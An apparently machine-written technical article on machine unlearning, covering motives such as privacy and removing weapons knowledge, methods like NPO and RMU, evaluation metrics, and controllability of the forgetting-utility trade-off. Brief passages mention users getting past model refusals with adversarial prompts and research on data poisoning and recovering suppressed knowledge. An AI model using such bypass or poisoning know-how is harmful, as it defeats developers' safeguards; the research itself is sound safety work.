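# Controllability in Machine Unlearning: Setting the Balance Between Forgetting and Utility

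## What machine unlearning is and what practitioners can adjust

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some of its training data. Researchers have worked on it since about 2015, first for simple classifiers and later for image generators and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Unlearning tends to damage abilities that the model should keep, so practitioners end up with some balance between how completely the model forgets and how useful it remains. It is hard to choose that balance in advance.

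### Why people remove data from models

Privacy law first motivated machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased, often called the right to be forgotten. Even after a company deletes a record from its database, a model trained on that record still holds patterns learned from it, and those patterns can contain sensitive details, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Machine Unlearning*.

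Copyright is another reason for unlearning. Authors have sued AI developers for using their texts, and *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), cites these lawsuits as grounds for removing books and articles from a model.

Some developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make pathogens more transmissible. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful questions, but users get around refusals with adversarial prompts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the knowledge stays safer even when someone gets past its refusals. They acknowledge that much of this knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, so they suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

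A privacy request covers particular records, but removing weapons knowledge requires someone to decide where the dangerous part ends and ordinary chemistry begins. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified dataset. Most researchers use the word for both tasks and apply the same methods to both. The distinction still matters for judging success, because only a specified dataset makes it clear what the model would have been without that data.

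### Exact and approximate unlearning

The full training data $D$ consists of the forget set $D_f$, whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. The retrained model is the one a developer would get by training from scratch on $D_r$ alone.

Training involves chance, such as random starting values and a random order of examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. In the general form that Yoon and colleagues give, an unlearning procedure succeeds to within a tolerance $\tau$ if

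$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P_{\text{unlearned}},\ P_{\text{retrained}}\big)\le \tau .$$

Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning allows them to differ, and the researcher chooses whether to measure the difference between the models' parameters or between their outputs. One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. It requires that no outcome be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one distribution as under the other, apart from a small allowance $\delta$.

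Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, but it takes too much computation for a large model. SISA, another exact method, takes less because it splits the training data into parts and saves checkpoints during training, so the developer has to redo only the affected portion after a deletion. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says even this overhead is prohibitive for LLMs. The developer also has to repeat the work because deletion requests arrive one after another, as *FIT to Forget* (2026) stresses. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart, each with a 30-day deadline, so the developer cannot wait and handle both requests at once.

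In practice, approximate unlearning means briefly training the original model further and then testing it. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) timed seven methods for making a seven-billion-parameter model forget a set of news articles. Training took between 23 and 81 minutes on two data-center GPUs. In return, the developer gives up formal guarantees, which remain out of reach for LLMs.

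For an LLM, the retain set would be nearly the whole training corpus, which the person doing the unlearning often cannot store or access. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a typical substitute, which combines text closely related to the forget set with general text such as Wikipedia articles. It is not settled how close the related text should be. Li and colleagues collected biology and cybersecurity texts to protect harmless knowledge in those fields, then found that their method worked better with general text alone, because training on text too similar to the forget set made the model relearn what it was supposed to forget.

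### The standard objective

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss rise fastest. Ordinary training takes many small steps the opposite way:

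$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

Unlearning needs two losses. The forgetting loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is low when the model no longer reflects the forget set, and the retaining loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The standard approach multiplies each by a fixed weight and minimizes the total:

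$$\text{total loss}=w_f\,\mathcal{L}_f+w_r\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

Hwang and Lim (2025), in *Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting*, call this the de facto standard in approximate unlearning. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) uses no weights, which amounts to setting both to one, while Li and colleagues put a single weight on the retaining loss and Shkabrii and colleagues put one on the forgetting loss. These differences are mostly cosmetic, because what matters is the ratio of the two weights. Multiplying both by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten under plain gradient descent, and almost no effect under AdamW, the optimizer that most of this work uses. Where the gradients of the two losses conflict, a step that lowers one loss can raise the other.

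### Four basic methods

Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set and has no loss term for retaining other knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's usefulness soon drops to zero and its answers turn to gibberish. The updates from an example do not shrink once the model has forgotten it, so the parameters keep changing.

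Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. The version that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) test in *TOFU*, another benchmark, has a total loss of $-L(D_f)+L(D_r)$, where $L$ is the usual prediction loss. Each step pairs forget examples with randomly drawn retain examples.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but measures it relative to the original model. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability of an answer to the original one, NPO minimizes the average of

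$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The effect is gradient ascent with a brake: the push on each answer fades as $r$ falls toward zero. Practitioners often add a retaining loss to it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It moves the activations at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector on forget-set text, so that later layers receive nothing useful, and keeps them close to the original model's on retain-set text.

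### What a practitioner can set

All of these methods have a learning rate and a training length, and most have other constants. The table lists the ones Shkabrii and colleagues varied in their comparison.

| Method | Constants besides learning rate and training length | What a larger value does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | none | – |
| Gradient difference | retain weight $\alpha$ | gives more weight to the retain set |
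| NPO | $\beta$; retain weight $\alpha$ and type of retaining loss, if there is one | larger $\beta$ makes the push fade sooner |
| RMU | length $c$ of the random target vector; retain weight $\alpha$; choice of layer | larger $c$ puts the target farther out |

The constants make it hard to predict how a model will behave after unlearning. In NPO, for example, the gradient for each answer is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1. Once an answer has become ten thousand times less likely, the factor is still 0.57 if $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.02 if $\beta=0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. But a practitioner cannot work out from $\beta$ how many questions the finished model will still answer. The effect of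 RMU's retain weight is no easier to predict, and Shkabrii and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,200 on two of their benchmarks.

Practitioners can also make choices outside the loss function. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) separates a method's objective from its scope, the part of the model it changes. For instance, RMU often updates only a few matrices in three neighboring layers, whereas gradient ascent usually updates all of the model's weights.

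Researchers commonly fix most of these settings by habit. Maini and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, batches of 32 examples and five epochs (passes through the forget set). Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for the gradient-based methods, but allowed up to ten epochs and stopped early if the model's score on the retain set fell below that of the retrained model. This stopping rule works in a benchmark, but a company that uses unlearning because it cannot afford to retrain has no retrained model for comparison.

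### Measures and benchmarks

For classifiers, researchers usually report accuracy on the forget set, the retain set, and test data that the model never trained on. For language models, they often replace accuracy with word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

Most evaluations add a membership inference attack, a test that tries to infer from a model's behavior whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss, since models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on. After good unlearning, the loss on the forget set should be similar to the loss on comparable text the model never saw. A loss that stays too low or becomes abnormally high reveals the forget set. Lee and colleagues saw both failures when they unlearned news articles. On their privacy-leakage score, the retrained model gets 0 and anything within 5 points counts as a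 success. Gradient difference scored 108, which indicates far too much forgetting. Gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set scored −96, barely better than the original model's −99.8.

The same experiment shows that accuracy on the forget set can be too low. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forgotten articles. The retrained model, which had never seen those articles, still scored 33.1, because some answers can be guessed or learned from other sources. Gradient ascent scored 0 on both the forget set and the retain set.

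Much of the work on language models relies on three benchmarks:

- TOFU tests whether a model can forget 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors, each the subject of 20 questions, while it keeps the rest.
- MUSE tests the forgetting of news articles and Harry Potter books against six criteria, including word-for-word copying, privacy leakage and the handling of repeated requests.
- WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

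TOFU and MUSE both include a retrained model for comparison. WMDP can't include one because the knowledge it covers comes from the model's general training, so the target is 25% accuracy, which is what random guessing would achieve on its four-option questions. Researchers pair WMDP with a test of general knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues recently reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its score on the general test fell by 0.2 percentage points.

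Scores like these depend on how the questions are worded. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) consider existing benchmarks unreliable and want each forgotten fact tested under many phrasings. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which paraphrasing a question or a little further training brought back answers that a model seemed to have lost.

### The Pareto front

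There is often no single best model when two qualities matter. Suppose a developer has made five unlearned models with different settings. The figures below are invented, and higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Forgetting score (%) | Accuracy on the retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 78 |
| C | 80 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 88 |
| E | 50 | 85 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it forgets more and retains more, and D dominates E for the same reason. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C or E.

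A, B and D form the Pareto front because nothing in the table dominates them. Moving from B to A gains 10 points of forgetting but loses 18 points of accuracy, and moving from B to D gains 10 points of accuracy but loses 25 points of forgetting. The right choice depends on the purpose. A developer removing weapons knowledge might accept A, while one answering a minor copyright complaint might prefer D.

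A front drawn from a few runs shows only the best outcomes found so far, and an untried setting might dominate any of them. Drawing a fuller front takes a lot of computation. To compare seven methods on eight benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues had to run about 2,400 combinations of settings to learn the outcome of each, which took roughly 2,000 hours of computing time on high-end GPUs.

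## Efficacy and fidelity, the two qualities being balanced

Efficacy is how completely the targeted influence or knowledge is gone from a model, and fidelity is how well the model keeps everything else. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) uses both terms, while other papers use "forget quality" and "utility", or "removal" and "retention". The definitions don't specify how to tell that something is gone or what "everything else" includes.

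### Three standards of efficacy

The classic standard is how close the unlearned model is to the retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) measures this by comparing the two models' predictions on a general test set.

A model can meet this standard and still answer questions about the forget set correctly, as MUSE's retrained model did. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain why with a memorization score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020. For a training example $x$ with label $y$, the score is

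$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\Pr[f(x)=y \mid \text{trained with } x]-\Pr[f(x)=y \mid \text{trained without } x].$$

Suppose a photo of a cat is mislabeled as a chair. Only a model trained on this photo will label it a chair, so the photo's score is close to 1. A correctly labeled photo of a cat scores close to 0, because a model can learn to recognize it from the other cat photos. If the forget set contains only ordinary photos like the second one, the original model already meets the standard and the developer should leave it unchanged.

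This standard does not suit dangerous knowledge, because unlearning has failed if the model can still answer using what it learned from other texts. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with one never trained on any example of the subject, including those outside the forget set. They would call this task "unlearning" and the removal of particular examples "untraining", which is nearly the reverse of the usage Yoon and colleagues propose.

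Nobody can list every text that taught an LLM about a subject, so developers use a target known in advance, such as the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP. Guessing would score 12.5% on bioS, a test in which Shkabrii and colleagues give each invented person one of eight occupations. A score well below chance is a warning sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it retains information about them. Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining is often infeasible, but they want researchers to either justify their substitute or call the goal something else, such as non-disclosure.

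A third standard is that the forgotten examples leave no detectable trace. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tests this with "poisons", training examples altered on purpose. The researchers add random Gaussian noise to examples and record it. After unlearning, they check whether the recorded noise still correlates with the model's gradients. If the model retains nothing of the poisoned examples, the correlation should look no different from that of fresh noise. The methods they tried failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning.

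A model can meet one standard and fail another. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a membership inference attack may detect no sign that a model was trained on the texts in the forget set, even though the model retains knowledge of the dangerous subject from other texts. Such a test is suitable for a privacy request but of little use to a developer checking for weapons knowledge.

### What fidelity covers

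Fidelity is easiest to measure on the retain set, and many methods score well there because they train on that data. On TOFU, Shkabrii and colleagues found that two methods, including NPO, produced models with higher utility than the original. Both methods had trained the model on retain-set answers that also appear in the utility test, so the researchers counted any score above the original model's as 100%.

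Unlearning does more damage to retained knowledge that is closely related to the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) measures over-forgetting as the extra loss on a retained example compared with the retrained model, so damage that retraining would also cause does not count. For gradient ascent on a linear model, it proves that the extra loss concentrates on examples that resemble the forgotten one. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) found the same pattern in an image classifier that had to forget aquarium fish, one of its 100 classes. Several methods reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to a very low level, but they also reduced accuracy on the other classes, most of all on the four other kinds of fish.

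Researchers usually measure general ability with a broad exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The average score can hide damage in one area. If accuracy on one subject fell from 75% to the 25% expected from guessing and the other 56 subjects stayed the same, the average over subjects would drop by less than one percentage point.

### How a forgetting score can mislead

A forgetting score can improve a great deal while the model keeps the knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in models that take both images and text. Its benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when a picture showed the forgotten subject, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the question gave the subject's name instead. RMU had cut the link between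 the picture and the facts but left the facts in place. Gradient difference removed both the link and the facts, but accuracy on picture questions about retained subjects fell from 86.7% to 56.7%.

GEMMU also uses separate examples for training and testing, which none of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed did fully. In a typical case, accuracy on the forget set was lower for the training images than for new images of the same subjects, and accuracy on the retain set was higher. Testing on the training images therefore overstated both efficacy and fidelity. The gap was much larger for questions with images than for text alone. A password is always the same string, but photos of Tokyo Tower differ in angle, background and style, so a model can lose the ability to answer questions about five photos and still recognize the tower in others.

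Rewording a question can expose knowledge in a similar way. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions that depend on a forgotten fact without mentioning it. If a model should have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. They define forget quality as the share of the original accuracy that is gone:

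$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

One unlearning method estimates the weight changes caused by training on the forget set and subtracts them. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, its forget quality was 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backward from a false consequence to a false premise. Another method made the model more accurate on those backward questions than it had been before unlearning.

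Forgotten knowledge also came back easily. Storing the Llama model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, restored 86% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed. No method did well on all three of forgetting, robustness and reasoning. The method with the best forget quality on this model, 93.0%, halved the model's score on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little of the targeted knowledge. A language model wrote the questions, so some may be flawed, but the differences between question types are too large for flawed questions to explain easily.

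### Choosing a better measure

Some measures hold up better than others. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared five as part of a framework they call "unlearning with control":

- perplexity, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability
- ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one
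- exact memorization, the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true tokens before each one
- extraction strength, which depends on how much of the answer someone must supply before the model can finish it
- the difference between the predictions of the original and unlearned models, measured by KL divergence.

They scored a range of unlearned models before and after several attempts to recover the knowledge. They expected the scores to change, but a good measure should still rank the models in the same order, so they looked for a strong linear correlation between the two sets of scores. Extraction strength was the most reliable measure overall, and they chose it for both efficacy and fidelity.

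If an answer has $n$ tokens, and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest word for word, then

$$\text{extraction strength}=1-\frac{k}{n}.$$

A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest has an extraction strength of 0.7. Extraction strength should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. It is a stricter test of recall than exact memorization, which also counts common words that any model could predict. It can be too strict, because a model that gets only the last of ten tokens wrong scores 0.9 on exact memorization and 0 on extraction strength, though it may still store the fact.

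Extraction strength also depends on wording. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget 5% of TOFU, then mixed its weights with the original model's to restore performance on retained data. Extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.56 to 0.30 for the original wording, but stayed at about 0.24 for paraphrases. They take this kind of gap as a sign that gradient ascent had overfitted to the exact text.

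Later comparisons support the choice of extraction strength, with one exception. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) used more than 450 models to test whether each measure could distinguish models that had learned the target from models that had not, and whether its results held after compression and a little further training. Extraction strength again ranked first overall. Membership inference measures distinguished the models well, but their results were not robust. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures and rated extraction strength 0.875 out of 1, below a score based on the model's internal activations. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tests measures for models that handle images in the same way.

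Looking inside the model also matters for designing methods. An LLM predicts each next token from its final-layer activations. Shkabrii and colleagues' own method, PINT, makes these activations statistically independent of the tokens that should follow in the forget set, while keeping activations for retain-set text close to the original model's. After unlearning on TOFU, the researchers trained a linear predictor on each layer's activations and found that it recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT's model than from any other.

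The Gaussian-poison test gave the clearest result. PINT made the poison undetectable while the model kept 91% of its original utility, measured by how well it predicted clean text. The best of six other methods kept 63%. The researchers were testing their own method, but they gave all seven methods the same training budget and tuned the settings of each. The test used one model and artificial data, and later tests may detect traces that this one misses.

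On real text, how much utility a model lost through forgetting depended on how efficacy was measured. When Shkabrii and colleagues measured efficacy by asking about the facts in MUSE's news articles, every method lost at least a third of the model's utility before it matched the retrained model. When they measured word-for-word copying instead, PINT matched the retrained model and kept 91% of the model's utility.

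### Whether forgetting has to cost anything

The effect of a single small forgetting step on the retaining loss follows from calculus. Let the developer take one step that lowers the forgetting loss, $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_r(\theta).$$

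The dot product of the two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the dot product is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is zero, the retaining loss stays the same to first order. If it is negative, the retaining loss rises, which is called gradient conflict. For example, gradients of length 2 and 3 at an angle of 120° have a dot product of −3, so a step with $\eta=0.01$ raises the retaining loss by about 0.03. *GRU* (2025) reports such conflicts in LLMs, and *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses the dot product to measure how hard a forget set is to remove.

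Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the prediction loss on the forget set, so it conflicts with training on the retain set when ordinary training on the two sets would move the parameters in similar directions. This tends to happen when the two sets contain similar information.

A badly chosen forget set can add to the damage. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines unlearning requests that include data the model never learned. The gradient on this data overlapped with the retain set's gradient far more than the gradient on memorized data did. Including the never-learned data harmed the model and removed almost nothing.

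*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) cautions that the expansion is reliable only while the unlearned model stays close to the original. It also gives little information about a well-trained model, whose retaining loss is already near a minimum. Near that minimum, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_r$ is close to zero, so most of the damage comes from curvature and grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters move.

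### GEMMU's proposition

Chew and colleagues use this idea to ask when forgetting one subject must reduce a model's knowledge of others. Let $s_{\text{target}}$ score the model's knowledge of the subject to forget and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ its knowledge of other subjects. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ has dropped by at least $\gamma$. They measure the loss of other knowledge as the drop in $s_{\text{heldout}}$ from its value in the pre-trained model $\theta_0$.

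The first part of their Proposition 1 concerns knowledge that a developer added to $\theta_0$ by fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset. Forgetting this knowledge need not reduce fidelity, because the developer can go back to $\theta_0$, which never had it.

This part is true almost by definition, and it leaves out whatever else the fine-tuning taught. In TOFU, a single round of fine-tuning teaches the model about all 200 invented authors, so going back to $\theta_0$ would also erase its knowledge of the 180 or more it should remember. Under the proposition, this is not a loss, because $\theta_0$ did not know those authors either.

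The second part concerns knowledge that $\theta_0$ already has from pre-training. It rests on three assumptions about models near $\theta_0$:

- **A1.** Moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes $s_{\text{target}}$ by at most $Kd$.
- **A2.** The gradient of $s_{\text{heldout}}$ at $\theta_0$ has length at most $\varepsilon_0$, so small changes can improve the other knowledge only slowly.
- **A3.** Any change of length $d$ leaves $s_{\text{heldout}}$ at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2$ below its first-order approximation, for some $\mu>0$.

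By A1, a drop of $\gamma$ requires the parameters to move at least $\gamma/K$. By A2 and A3, moving a distance $d$ costs at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2-\varepsilon_0 d$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is smaller than $\mu\gamma/(2K)$, combining the two gives

$$\text{cost}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}\ >\ 0.$$

With the invented values $K=10$, $\mu=2$, $\varepsilon_0=0.02$ and $\gamma=1$, the loss of fidelity is at least 0.008. Doubling the amount of forgetting, $\gamma$, raises this minimum to 0.036, which is 4.5 times as large.

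The proof depends almost entirely on A3, which Chew and colleagues call a strong assumption. Under A3, a change in any direction eventually harms the other knowledge. If even one direction removes the target and leaves everything else intact, A3 is false and the proof fails. A3 therefore assumes much of the entanglement that would make forgetting harm other knowledge.

The minimum loss of fidelity can also be too small to matter. Shkabrii and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge that a 70-billion-parameter model had acquired in pre-training, yet the model's general knowledge barely declined.

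Chew and colleagues ran NPO with the same settings on real and invented faces and landmarks. The models lost most of the fine-tuned knowledge within the first epoch and the pre-trained knowledge much more slowly. This supports the claim that pre-trained knowledge is harder to remove, though the speed of forgetting doesn't measure how much unlearning harms the models' other abilities.

### How much belongs to the data and how much to the method

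An extreme case shows what the data alone can do. Suppose the forget set and the retain set contain the same examples, and a developer uses gradient difference with weights $w_f$ and $w_r$. The total loss is

$$-w_f L(D)+w_r L(D)=(w_r-w_f)\,L(D).$$

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the model unlearns everything if $w_f$ is larger and trains further if $w_r$ is larger. A different method would not help, because the same score now measures both efficacy and fidelity, and any gain in forgetting is an equal loss of fidelity.

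Yet the same request requires no change to the original model under the retrained-model standard, because a model trained on the retain set would learn everything in it. The conflict comes from requiring the model to fail on material it must also keep.

At the other extreme, efficacy and fidelity can coincide, leaving no trade-off to manage. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* describes a classifier trained on data in which an attacker had switched some labels. Undoing the damage should make the classifier more accurate, so accuracy on new data measures both qualities at once. However, none of the methods in the study removed the damage completely.

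The bioS test lies between these extremes and shows how much the result depends on the unlearning method. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter model the occupation and university major of 1,024 invented people. They then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping the majors. The forget set and the retain set describe the same people but contain different facts. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing. RMU also reduced accuracy on majors from 99% to 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, while PINT left it at 97%.

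The gap remained after the researchers tuned RMU's settings and layer. They attribute it to RMU's single target vector, which erases differences between representations, because the model needs those differences to answer other questions. PINT lets the representations differ as long as they do not reveal the forgotten tokens. The model and the data were the same, so the 78-point difference must come from the methods. But the model had learned these facts by fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether PINT could separate pre-trained facts as cleanly.

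How much unlearning damages a model's other knowledge also depends on how the model stores that knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on Wikipedia. For a varying share of the training, they let biology articles update only a small set of parameters, which separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They applied the same unlearning methods with the same data to all six models. At the same level of forgetting, two methods did about a quarter as much damage to the most separated models as to the least separated one. A third method reduced the damage by a factor of only 1.3, with overlapping error ranges. The special training may have changed the models in other ways, but neither the data nor the unlearning methods can explain the difference.

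*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a similar result for image generators, where the more a concept overlaps with its neighbors, the harder it is to remove robustly while keeping the rest. Such limits may apply only to certain kinds of method. *SCOPE* (2026) proves that the angles between forget-set and retain-set features determine the best trade-off for methods that delete fixed directions from a classifier's internal features. A method can do better if it first checks the input and deletes only when the input seems to belong to the forget set.

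The trade-off therefore depends partly on the data, including how the model has stored it, and partly on the method. A developer who gets a poor result from one method cannot tell from that result alone whether a better balance was possible.

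## What controllability means and why anyone wants it

When several balances between forgetting and utility are possible, someone has to choose one and then produce a model that has it. Controllability is the degree to which setting the control parameter yields the intended balance, across the useful range and without repeated trial runs. Researchers added it late to their lists of requirements for unlearning algorithms, and some lists still omit it.

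### How control entered the lists of requirements

In their 2024 survey, Li and colleagues name four properties of a good unlearning algorithm. Effectiveness means the model keeps nothing of the forgotten data. Efficiency means unlearning takes few resources and meets the legal deadline. Utility means the model stays as accurate on the remaining data as before, and compatibility means developers can easily apply the algorithm to existing models. *From Machine Learning to Machine Unlearning* (2024) has a similar list, with verifiability in place of compatibility. Verifiability means a membership inference test should give clearly different results for the original model and the unlearned one.

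*Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists completeness, efficiency and utility as its principles. The list omits control, although control is the paper's subject. The paper compares utility with that of the retrained model, whereas Li and colleagues compare it with that of the original. The original can be too strict a standard, because a model that never saw the forget set may be slightly worse at everything.

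In October 2025, Hwang and Lim included controllability among the properties of an ideal algorithm. Such an algorithm avoids conflict, meaning that no step makes either loss worse. It is optimal, meaning that its results lie on or near the Pareto front. It is also controllable, meaning that the user has an intuitive way to move along the front and select a result.

| List | Quality of the result | Practical demands | Control |
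|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | effectiveness, utility | efficiency, compatibility | – |
| *From Machine Learning to Machine Unlearning* | agreement with the retrained model, accuracy | low cost, verifiability | – |
| Feng and colleagues | completeness, utility | efficiency | the paper's subject, but not on its list |
| Hwang and Lim | conflict avoidance, optimality | – | controllability |

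*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConMU, a method with separate settings for trading each pair of those three qualities against each other. Ten months later, Feng and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to study controllable unlearning. That claim is hard to defend except for the kind of model they studied, which completes cropped pictures. Liu and colleagues credit earlier theoretical work with smooth control over the same three qualities, though only for simple models.

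Later methods have similar settings. *SUGAR* (2025) removes people's faces from image generators and has a distance setting that the vendor can adjust until vendor and requester agree on the level of forgetting. *FROC* (2025) lets the user of a language model set a limit on acceptable risk and choose how much weight to give forgetting and utility, although its experiments keep both weights at one.

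Controllability can also mean reversibility. *CAP* (2026) calls its unlearning controllable because a learned prompt suppresses the knowledge and removing the prompt restores it. The developer can therefore turn the forgetting on and off, which is useful but different from choosing how much the model forgets.

### Six parts that can fail separately

A developer who asks whether a method is controllable is really asking six questions:

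- Coverage: can the setting produce every balance that someone might reasonably want?
- Monotonic response: does a higher setting always give at least as much forgetting?
- Fine resolution: do small changes in the setting make small changes in the model?
- Low set-point error: is the level obtained close to the level requested?
- Repeatability: does the same setting give the same result in another run?
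- Transfer: does it give the same result for a new forget set or a new model?

Covering the range of forgetting strengths matters because methods can look alike over part of it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several methods for removing hazardous knowledge on three model architectures. Under light forgetting, all of them kept about 97% to 99% of the original utility, with overlapping error ranges. As forgetting grew stronger, gradient ascent lost utility fastest on every architecture, which a test at one light setting would have missed.

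A higher setting does not always mean more forgetting. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports results for different values of RMU's constant $c$, the length of its random target vector, when making Llama-2-7B forget 1% of TOFU. Extraction strength on the forget set, which should fall, was 0.80 before unlearning. It was 0.51 at $c=1$, 0.43 at $c=2$, 0.51 again at $c=4$, 0.48 at $c=5$ and 0.41 at $c=10$. Someone who raised $c$ from 2 to 4 to get a little more forgetting would have got less. Coverage was also poor, since every value of $c$ from 0 to 10 gave a result between 0.41 and 0.51.

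A control's resolution can be too coarse, as with the number of epochs for which ConMU trains its helper model. Liu and colleagues found that going from two epochs to three raised their privacy score by 26%, and no setting in between is available because the number must be whole. Toward the top of the range, 66% more running time raised the score by less than 5%.

Poor repeatability also limits resolution. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) removes mathematical reasoning that a model gained through reinforcement learning, and uses the learning rate to set the strength of the unlearning. The unlearned model still solved 41 of 150 forget-set problems at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, 37 at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 28 at $10^{-5}$. Three runs at the middle rate, with different random seeds, gave 37, 37 and 41, which is close enough to rule out a lucky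 run. But the 41 matches the result at the lowest rate, so a developer could rely on the difference between the lowest and highest rates and not on the difference between the lower two.

Transfer is harder to achieve. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied gradient difference, NPO and a method based on KL divergence to two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On Llama, NPO lowered the forget-set score by 22.9 points, gradient difference by 6.3 and the KL method by only 2.0. Gradient difference and the KL method also changed the retain-set score by no more than 1.5 points. On Qwen, all three methods lowered the forget-set score by 21.7 to 26.8 points and the retain-set score by 11.3 to 24.3 points. Differences in tuning could account for part of this. A developer who had tried gradient difference or the KL method only on Llama would have expected far less forgetting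 and damage on Qwen than occurred.

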